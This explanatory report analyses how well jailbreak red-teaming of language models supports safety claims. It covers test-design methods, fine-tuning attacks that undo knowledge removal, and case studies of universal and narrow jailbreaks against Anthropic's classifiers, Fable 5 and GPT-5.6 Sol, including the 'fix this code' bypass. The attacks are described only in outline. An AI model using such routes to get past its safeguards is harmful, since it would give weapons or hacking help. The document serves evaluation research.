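*RACC* (2026) proposes scoring a set of jailbreak tests by how well it covers safety-related concepts in the model's internal representations, instead of by the attack types people have named. This could reveal when a test set's thousands of prompts all resemble one another. But the method finds those concepts from a calibration set of harmful prompts that people choose by category, so the score may also miss any kind of harm they leave out.

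### Covering every pair

Attackers can also combine entries from a list. Suppose the publisher wants to test three options for each of four factors: language, channel, framing and number of messages. There are 81 combinations, but the publisher can include every pair of options from different factors by running just nine of them.

| Test | Language | Channel | Framing | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
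| 1 | English | Typed | Direct question | 1 |
| 2 | English | Photo | Invented scene | 10 |
| 3 | English | Speech | Quiz | 3 |
| 4 | Portuguese | Typed | Invented scene | 3 |
| 5 | Portuguese | Photo | Quiz | 1 |
| 6 | Portuguese | Speech | Direct question | 10 |
| 7 | Zulu | Typed | Quiz | 10 |
| 8 | Zulu | Photo | Direct question | 3 |
| 9 | Zulu | Speech | Invented scene | 1 |

Any two options from different columns, such as Zulu and ten messages, appear together in exactly one row. Software engineers call such a table a covering array. A t-way covering array includes every combination of options for any t factors, so this one is 2-way, or pairwise. A 3-way array for the same factors needs 27 tests. The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Thirteen factors with three options each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 27 tests are enough to cover every pair.

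Nine refusals would support a claim about the other 72 combinations if every possible failure depended on at most two factors. For example, if photos of invented scenes made the chatbot reveal the ending regardless of the language or number of messages, test 2 would have exposed the problem. The claim also requires either that the chatbot's failures be reliable or that the publisher repeat each test.

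Now suppose the chatbot reveals the ending only when the question is in Portuguese, in a photo and inside an invented scene. Test 5 combines Portuguese with a photo, test 2 combines a photo with an invented scene, and test 4 combines Portuguese with an invented scene. The chatbot passes all nine tests because none of them contains all three options. The tests include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three options.

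### How many factors does a failure need?

The case for covering arrays therefore depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this in ordinary software between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For example, a program that fails only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2 has a two-factor failure. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that researchers have never found a failure that needed more than six factors. If that holds for a new program, a 6-way array would catch every failure that testing all combinations would catch. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it can't guarantee finding every defect.

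This bridging premise has real support, but the support comes from conventional programs. Programmers write explicit conditions, few of which involve seven variables. A language model has no such conditions, and its answer can depend on many small features of a prompt at once. Attackers can also deliberately combine many ingredients in one attack, whereas ordinary bugs are accidental.

The closest test of the premise on AI models used harmless noise instead of attacks. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four small open models on 1,500 questions about photos. They altered each photo in five ways, such as blurring, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, with four strengths for each alteration. This produced 20 versions of each photo and 20 of each question, which make 400 combinations. Wan and Wang ran all 400, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would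 have missed.

Passing every alteration separately did not guarantee passing them in combination. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one combination on 28.7% of the questions it answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single alterations. For Qwen3-VL, the share was 25.8%. The models failed only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the combination tests, respectively, so an average over all tests would have made both look almost perfect.

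The table shows what share of these vulnerable questions a tester would have found with 25 combination tests per question.

| How the tester chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 designs) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke the other three models | 80% | 80% |

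The covering arrays beat random choice on average but missed almost half of the vulnerable questions, and one failure shows why. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when either the photo was slightly blurred or the question contained a few confused characters, but answered "Brown" when both were true. The arrays treated the kind and strength of each alteration as separate factors, so this failure involved four factors and a pairwise array could easily miss it. If Wan and Wang had treated "slight blur" as a single option, the failure would have involved two factors, but covering every pair would then have taken all 400 tests. A developer's claim to have tested every pair is therefore hard to interpret without the list of factors.

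These results measure wrong answers about photos, so the percentages don't apply to jailbreaks. Random variation explains little of the gap, because about 90% of the Qwen failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, and fewer than 1% of matched passes turned into failures. The last row of the table shows that the record of what broke other models was a better guide than the covering arrays, which is encouraging for developers who have tested earlier models. However, that record can't identify a kind of combination that nobody has tried on any model.

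Testers can partly make up for these weaknesses. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault may depend on more factors than an array covers, so testers typically combine arrays with other methods, such as random testing. For conversations, the number of messages also doesn't capture their order. Because system failures often depend on the order of events, NIST has developed measures of how many orderings a set of tests includes. A tester could apply these measures to gradual escalation, where the same ten messages may succeed in one order and fail in another.

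### When new tests stop finding new failures

A tester who distrusts lists may instead continue until saturation, the point at which new tests stop turning up new failures. Suppose the publisher's testers find 14 working tricks in the first week, five more in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. These counts alone don't establish that the testers have found nearly all the working tricks.

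The same numbers would appear if the testers had run out of ideas. Their discoveries can only come from tricks they think to try, so the count levels off once they have used those up, however many other tricks remain. In Wan and Wang's data, for example, a tester who knew only three of the five photo alterations and three of the five question alterations could run all 144 combinations of those alterations and their strengths, but would find only about three fifths of the vulnerable Qwen questions on average. That share varied substantially with which alterations the tester knew.

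A second team can help to tell the two explanations apart. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish by catching two samples from a lake and seeing how many fish are in both. If team A finds a tricks, team B finds b, and m are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

With 12 tricks from team A, 10 from team B and 6 in common, the estimate is 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all the tricks are equally easy to find. Two teams that have read the same papers will find the same tricks, which makes m larger and the estimated total too low. Tricks that are hard for everyone to find also make the estimate too low. A small overlap therefore shows that many tricks are missing, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that few are, because the teams may just think alike.

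A month without new failures is therefore stronger evidence if new testers with different backgrounds joined during it. The evidence is weaker if the developer was blocking close variants of each trick as testers reported it, because the testers may then have needed new ideas to keep finding failures at their earlier rate.

### Unknown hazards in the driving standard

Engineers who test driving systems also can't list everything that might happen. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a car ahead and brake suddenly.

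The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, it requires engineers to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly. For the unknown ones, they must show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, using tests that represent the range of possible scenarios. Before release, the manufacturer must also plan how it will monitor cars on the road, because unidentified hazards may appear later.

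The standard thus replaces the question of whether the list is complete with the question of how often a car will meet something dangerous that isn't on the list. Engineers can answer the second question by driving, because ordinary roads present unlisted hazards along with listed ones. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of emergency braking. The system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people drive M kilometres a year in total and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is B = M/A. The example assumes that false braking follows a Poisson distribution, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. The probability of driving a distance τ without a false braking is then $e^{-\tau/B}$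 for a system that is just at the limit. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\tau = -B\ln 0.05 \approx 3B$$

This is the same rule of three, applied to kilometres instead of attempts. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed ways to reduce road testing. Every method had gaps in its justification or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

An AI developer can't simply apply this approach to jailbreaks. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool a system that checks for hands on the wheel. ISO's definition of misuse also leaves out any use intended to cause harm.

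The exclusion makes sense because a constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption for road signs but not for attackers. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can use it a thousand times in a day and post it online, so the rate during testing may be far below the rate a month later. The standard's approach suits a chatbot's ordinary users much better. A developer can also borrow its plan for monitoring after release, which helps with attackers too if the developer can recognise a successful attack in its records.

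### Testing against a stronger attacker

Che and colleagues argue for testing language models with a safety margin like the one engineers build into structures, despite Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about such margins for software. Evaluators who only try prompts can't establish a model's worst behaviour, because some untested prompt may produce something worse. They should therefore also test under a relaxed threat model, which assumes an attacker with more power than real outsiders have. For instance, the evaluator might alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or change its internal activations while it runs. If evaluators struggle to get harmful help from a model even with these powers, someone who can only type should find it harder still.

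Shah and colleagues propose giving Google DeepMind's red teams milder advantages, such as looser filter thresholds, based on the same reasoning. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, or bringing in outsiders, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. They say that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

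The argument has a gap even when the red team really is stronger. Let W be the set of attacks that an outsider could run and S the set that the red team could run. If S includes everything in W, the outsider's best attack can't be better than the red team's best possible attack. But the test reveals only the best attack that the red team actually found:

$$\text{best}(W)\le \text{best}(S),\qquad \text{found}(S)\le \text{best}(S)$$

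The developer needs to show that best(W) is at most found(S), and neither inequality shows this. A red-teamer who has many tools but only an afternoon may do worse than an outsider who spends a month with one tool. The developer therefore needs evidence both that the red team searched well and that it had every option an outsider has.

### When is a stronger attacker really stronger?

Some advantages do leave the red team with every option that outsiders have, while others only make the red team different.

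| Advantage | Does the red team keep every option that an outsider has? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the safeguards | Yes, since it can ignore what it knows | It may concentrate on weaknesses that the documents suggest |
| A looser filter | Yes | It may not think of the message that would get through |
| More time per person | Yes | Thousands of outsiders may have more time in total |
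| More expertise | In principle | Experts may skip attacks that seem too simple |
| Stronger versions of the same attacks | Only if it also runs the weaker ones | The weaker versions may work where the strong ones fail |

The looser filter is the clearest case. Suppose the filter gives each message a danger score from 0 to 1 and normally blocks scores of 0.5 or more, but the developer raises the cutoff to 0.8 for the test. Every message that gets past the normal filter scores below 0.5, so it also gets past the looser one. The same is true of any attack that would beat the normal filter, including one nobody has invented. Loosening the filter can only add working attacks, which should make it easier to find one.

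Attack strength is a less reliable scale. Wan and Wang tested models on all 25 combinations of photo and question alterations at maximum strength. Of the questions that passed these and all the earlier tests, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL still failed in some other combination. The strongest version of an alteration didn't contain the weaker ones. For example, the maximum level of typing errors could misspell different words from the level below.

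A developer can repair this by making the red team run the simple attacks as well as the elaborate ones. Clymer and colleagues go further in their example safety case, which concerns novices. The red team may submit any input, its members must be more competent on average than the novices, and they must have competitive resources and good incentives. The system doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts, because bans would slow down the test. Instead, the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban to their recorded time. Without that correction, comparing hours would make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

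How much a failed attack should count depends on what would have happened if the system were unsafe. Kaur shows that the value of a red-team test lies in how well it separates the safe and unsafe possibilities, not in how often its attacks succeed. For a test in which the attackers fail, the evidence for safety is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{attackers fail}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{attackers fail}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

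If a red team would always fail against a safe system and would fail against an unsafe one 10% of the time, its failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by ten. If it would fail against an unsafe system 90% of the time, its failure multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. Giving the team more power helps when it makes the team less likely to fail against an unsafe system. But if an attack breaks nearly every system, safe or unsafe, its success is only weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

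### Do attacks on the model predict attacks by prompt?

Che and colleagues tested whether the effects of attacks that alter a model predict the effects of prompt attacks on it. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model. They saved eight versions of the model during each method and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds that alter the model itself, and measured how much its score rose on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

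The most powerful attacks used fine-tuning, which means further training on a small amount of new material. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. As a stricter check, researchers linked to the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that was hidden from the other authors. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

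Other ways of altering the model were less powerful but better predicted the results of prompt attacks. Models that recovered more knowledge after pruning (the removal of some weights) or after fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to recover more under prompt attacks. This correlation was weaker for the secret attack but still held. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, which suggests that quite different attacks exploit related weaknesses. This gives some support for a shared cause, at least among these models.

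The bound from fine-tuning is cautious but very loose. The table gives scores on the biology questions for the best version of each of four removal methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Removal method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
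| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompt attacks recovered almost nothing from the first model and 14 percentage points from the second, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge in both. A developer who ran only the fine-tuning test would have learned little about which model better resists prompt attacks. The harder-test argument applies only to a system that passes the harder test, and none of these models clearly did. The fourth came closest to passing, but it had lost much of its ability to write fluently.

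The counts of 64 and 60 also overstate the evidence because the 65 models aren't independent. All of them came from the same original, and most were successive versions of one another. In a second experiment on jailbreaks, with nine models trained to refuse or comply, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but the sample was too small to show a reliable correlation between the two. Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

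The five exceptions to the bound are possible because fine-tuning and prompting are different attacks, and the fine-tuning tests did not include the prompt attacks. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also use any prompt available to an ordinary user, but these tests compared fine-tuned models given plain questions with unaltered models given clever ones. A tester could make the ordering stricter by running the prompt attacks on the fine-tuned models too. Either way, the result covers only the model, so a developer whose safety depends on a separate input or output filter would have to weaken and attack that filter as well.

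Anyone can alter a model whose weights are public, so attacks that do this belong in its actual threat model, not a relaxed one. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples undid every removal method that left the model useful.

### An easy task as a stand-in

The harder-test argument can apply to the request as well as the attacker. Red-teaming a whole domain takes a lot of work, so a developer may instead test one harmful task that should be especially easy to get help with. The argument is that if nobody can get the model to help with that task, nobody will get help with the more difficult or dangerous ones.

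*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses hacking exercises as proxy tasks in a related argument, that a model lacks the ability to assist in serious cyberattacks. The paper considers these tasks adequate only if failure to score above the threshold implies that the risk is of no concern. For ability, it is often plausible to infer failure on harder tasks from failure on easier ones, because a model that can't find a flaw in a simple practice program probably can't find one in the software of a power station.

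A task that is easy for a model to do may still be hard to get past its safeguards. The best-known harmful requests are often simple to answer, but developers have probably trained models hardest to refuse them. Protection can also differ sharply between neighbouring subjects. In FAR.AI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most plain biology requests but few about chemicals or explosives, so a biology request would have been a poor test of that model's defences against chemical weapons requests.

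The stand-in has to be the least protected request in the domain. More exactly, for the stand-in s and every other request r, each attack that unlocks r must also unlock s:

$$\{\text{attacks that unlock } r\}\subseteq\{\text{attacks that unlock } s\}$$

A tester can check this on a sample by running many attacks on many requests and looking for attacks that unlock some request r but not the stand-in s. GPT-4o-mini's results in English and Chinese show how much the choice of s matters. Most of the requests that got unsafe answers in English also got them in Chinese, so testing any of these would have exposed both weaknesses. But two requests got unsafe answers only in English. A tester who used one of those as the stand-in would have concluded that Chinese was safe, although the model failed more often in Chinese.

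Wan and Wang's experiment gives some reason to hope that good stand-ins exist. About five times as many questions failed in two or more combinations as would have if every question had the same chance of failing. If harmful requests follow the same pattern, testing a few fragile ones would reveal a large share of the working attacks. But a tester who finds the fragile requests with old attacks assumes they will also be fragile under new ones.

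The model must also be able to do the task when its safeguards are off, because otherwise a failed attack may only reflect the model's lack of knowledge. And the developer must not have used the task, or closely related ones, to train or tune the safeguards, because a filter can learn to block one well-known request every time while leaving the rest of the domain unprotected.

In Clymer and colleagues' design, experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and the red team can attack them in any order. Red-teamers who are paid for the requests they unlock have good reason to look for the least protected ones first. The developer still has to show that the set represents the domain, but doesn't have to know in advance where the safeguards are weakest.

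## What did developers claim, and what did later attacks show?

People keep attacking a system after its developer publishes test results, so we can sometimes check whether the conclusions about untested attacks were right. Three cases since 2025 are well documented publicly: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (a set of filters), its model Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the claims in these cases are of the form "our testers found no universal jailbreak", which later attacks can't make false. If the publisher announces that its testers spent 100 hours without getting the chatbot to reveal an ending, and a reader succeeds the next day, the announcement is still true. The reader has refuted only the conclusion most people would draw from it, that the endings are hard to get.

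### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules that allow, for example, help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. In the paper that introduced them in early 2025, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak. The classifiers also cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

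Anthropic then challenged the public to break the system. Participants succeeded after five days, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of combined work, and one of their methods was a universal jailbreak, according to *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on the news site The Decoder.

The challenge didn't disprove any of the earlier figures. The 4.4% is an average success rate, which doesn't limit how well the best attack works, and the red-teamers had failed for 3,000 hours. But it was a mistake to infer from those hours that the next 3,000 would go the same way.

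The successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, is cheaper to run and refuses fewer harmless requests. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. That is less than half the time that the public spent on the first system. Suppose that attackers had found universal jailbreaks in the first system at a constant average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would then be

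$$e^{-1700/3700}\approx 63\%$$

A successor no stronger than the original would therefore pass this test more often than not. This calculation is rough because it takes the rate from a single discovery and assumes that the public and Anthropic's red-teamers are equally skilled. Still, the absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of improvement than the count of serious vulnerabilities. One in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate Anthropic has measured for any of its defences.

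Some of the attacks that beat the first system also made the model's answers worse. On a set of very hard science questions, its score fell from 74% to as low as 32%, depending on the technique. Such an attack would not count as a universal jailbreak if a developer defines one as giving answers as good as those from unrestricted access. Anthropic was not very reassured by the drop, because the variation between techniques suggests that attackers could find new ones that reduce accuracy less.

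The 1,700 hours also predate a change in how people find jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the US think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack in February 2026. The attack improves itself using only the target's responses. Hours of human effort are a poor guide to how long a system would resist such an attack.

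Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers covered weapons, and the company never claimed that Claude as a whole was hard to jailbreak, although headlines about thousands of hours of testing may have given that impression. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team at the AI Security Institute took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of harm. He doesn't name the model, but he attributes such differences to companies' deliberate investment in a few subjects. His team has also found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and has broken every system it has tested.

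### Three descriptions of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected security organisations could use, but has much stronger safeguards. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead.

Anthropic described the search for universal jailbreaks three times that month, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) at launch, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* three days later, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) when the model returned.

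| Date | What Anthropic said testers had not found | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Any universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside bounty programme; any that worked on long agentic tasks "so far", in tests by outside organisations | The AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test |
| June 12 | Any universal jailbreak, in thousands of hours of work by several groups | Somebody would probably find one eventually |
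| June 30 | Any universal jailbreak up to that date | Expert researchers were still looking |

On June 12, Anthropic described the outside organisations' result without its earlier limit to long agentic tasks, and did not mention the Institute's progress. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for the model, reports that the Institute built a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

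Whether this makes the June 12 statement false depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic defined it as one that lets a person use the model as if it had no safeguards. An attack could work on long tasks without meeting that definition. But a customer who had read only the later statement would not have known how much progress the Institute had made.

The launch announcement also included an outside partner's test of single messages about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques. That result may be correct, but the techniques were static, and skilled people needed only hours to build a single-message attack that worked.

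### The order of June 12

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards by presenting the work as ordinary code repair. The model identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government did not detail its concern in its letter, so its reasoning is only partly public. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

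Anthropic argued that the finding was consistent with its claims, because it had said that narrow jailbreaks existed and this was at most a narrow one. It later added that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block a wide margin of probably harmless work, and it said that Amazon's technique had got past them only for work within that margin. The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* reported that the security specialist Katie Moussouris went further and argued that nobody had jailbroken anything. In her view, the model had done work that defenders need every day by finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix.

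OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a general reason to worry less about narrow jailbreaks. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially. This is true if one block ends the attempt. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting through each of 50 steps completes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry blocked steps needs only about 56 tries on average to complete all 50. The argument therefore depends on the developer noticing the blocked attempts and banning the account.

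The opposing view is that any working bypass matters when the underlying model is dangerous enough. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects. In hacking, for example, a single unknown flaw in widely used software can give an attacker access to thousands of systems, and an attacker who has found it may not need the jailbreak again. They also point out that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own models and have reason to understate it.

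Anthropic was right that one narrow jailbreak does not contradict a claim that testers have found no universal jailbreak. It was also right that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would keep nearly every new model off the market. The published evidence also suggests that Amazon's technique did little harm, since an attacker could have got the same output from weaker models.

However, that evidence covers only the code that the Amazon researchers tried. To conclude that the technique would never produce anything more dangerous, Anthropic must also assume that the safeguards would have stopped the same approach on harder targets. Its account of how the classifiers separate harmless from harmful work gives some support for this assumption, but the weaker models' results don't, because they cover only what was in the report.

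Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work. The demonstration code fits that description least well, because Anthropic later listed exploit development among the things the classifiers should block. A defender may write the same code to test a fix that an attacker writes to break in, so people can reasonably disagree about whether this was defensive work or exploit development. At launch, Anthropic had reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests. That result can still be correct, but it was wrong to infer from it that nobody could get the model to write an exploit.

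### Why the government lifted the order

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports weeks of negotiation and an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new safeguards against jailbreaks. Anthropic had trained a classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and promised the government earlier access to powerful models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

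According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It has passed a test only on the attack it was built to stop, like the publisher's filter after its repair for photographed questions. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the government had found too weak to leave in public use. The two judgements can be consistent, since strong safeguards can have a known vulnerability. But calling safeguards "strong" says little about whether they are fit for public use when nobody has agreed on how serious a vulnerability must be to rule them out.

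### How the severity framework rates breadth

After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for such disputes, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

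- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth. This treats universality as a matter of degree, which is better than asking whether a jailbreak is universal, because sources set different thresholds for that. But assessors can count only the tasks that somebody has tried, so a jailbreak tested on one program will look narrow even if it would have worked on many others. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the total score but not lower it.

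A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0, however broad it is. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Every scanner detects it today, so the same result would now get level 0. By this rule, Anthropic's evidence about weaker models would put Amazon's finding at level 0 too.

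The draft also includes part of the case against Anthropic. Assessors may raise the level if a technique has produced something severe enough on its own, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in common software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

CNAS had proposed a similar scale a few days before the order ended. Unlike the draft, it would separately rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for a single message, a conversation or a long agentic task. That rating would have recorded the AI Security Institute's progress with Fable 5 between its first hours and its first days.

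Anthropic has since begun to qualify its claims by severity. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the top of the scale, the claim does not rule out jailbreaks at level 3. A reader who remembers the earlier wording could easily take it as a promise about universal jailbreaks of any severity.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In the week of July 13, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol among their 1,500 variants. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also worked on the July tests. Read in that order, the two reports seem to show a later attack overturning the July result.

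The finding was probably older than the pass. On July 9, OpenAI reported that the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, which is the likely source of the August remark. Some of the jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed just as capable when testers used them. OpenAI did not publish what class of attack the jailbreaks belonged to.

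The table compares the Institute's tests with three other searches for universal jailbreaks of the model.

| Who searched | How | What they could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated search, over 700,000 hours of computing on one type of chip | Its own system | The best attack solved 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks, and 0% after repairs |
| Four private firms | People and programs, for more than a month | Classifier verdicts and the safety monitor's reasoning | OpenAI repaired everything they found before launch |
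| AI Security Institute | Several rounds of testing and repair | The same, plus the exact wording of the safety policy | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 static attacks | The model's replies, which they didn't use to revise the attacks | None |

These results don't contradict one another, because Timm and colleagues ran only a fixed set of attacks. FAR.AI was also right to say in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Sol "held against every attack we ran". That doesn't mean Sol had no universal jailbreaks, but a buyer comparing models on the leaderboard could easily think so. FAR.AI launched the leaderboard on July 29, almost three weeks after OpenAI had published evidence to the contrary.

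The tests supported OpenAI's own claims less well. OpenAI had written that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it wanted attackers to need considerable time and effort to find them. Testers with the Institute's access, who could see classifier verdicts as they worked, often needed only a few hours. Outsiders can't see those verdicts, so they would probably need longer, though the tests don't show how much longer. But once someone has found a jailbreak, anyone who learns it can use it without seeing the verdicts, until OpenAI repairs the weakness.

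The amount of effort OpenAI reported was a poor guide to whether other attacks remained to be found. Its automated search used the equivalent of about 80 years of computing on a single chip. The strongest attack it found barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model scored 83.0% on the hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the model solved one task in ten using the attack, and none after repairs. OpenAI presented the 0% as a result for that attack only. The Institute's testers showed, either before or afterwards, that other attacks existed.

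OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that the Institute reported, but the testers found more in the next round. The repairs evidently didn't stop every attack similar to the ones that prompted them, and the Institute expects further work to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI's published figures also show uneven protection across subjects. On deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of the dangerous hacking cases.

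Governments and companies applied different standards to the two models. Fable 5 was unavailable to all customers for more than two weeks because of Amazon's narrow finding. The Institute's findings about Sol were much broader, but OpenAI still released the model to the public after repairs. The US government had restricted access to GPT-5.6 before its general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, but it did not recall the model afterwards. If any working bypass of a dangerous model were enough reason to withdraw it, the case for withdrawing Sol would have been clearer than the case for withdrawing Fable 5.

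In August, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to an updated version of Sol. The July pass and the Institute's jailbreaks both came from tests of the previous version, so anyone who cites either as evidence about the updated version has to argue that the update left the relevant safeguards unchanged.

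## How should a safety case state the limits of its evidence?

Readers could easily conclude more from the tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than the tests could support, because the announcements left out the premises connecting the tests to the conclusion. A safety case should state those premises. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues concerns an assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Its top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm.

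### Four claims about the test

The developer first argues that only one route to harm could add that much risk. It then argues that its safeguard tests give a cautious estimate of the risk from that route. Four claims support this second argument, and each goes beyond what the testers observed.

| Claim | What it extends the results to | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask for | Other requests on the same route to harm | Expert judgement |
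| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | The released product | A comparison of the two systems, plus expert judgement |
| The red-teamers are abler than the expected attackers, with good resources and incentives | Attacks that the red team didn't try | Facts about hiring, pay and access |
| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | Conversations that no tester sees | Argument, partly from earlier research |

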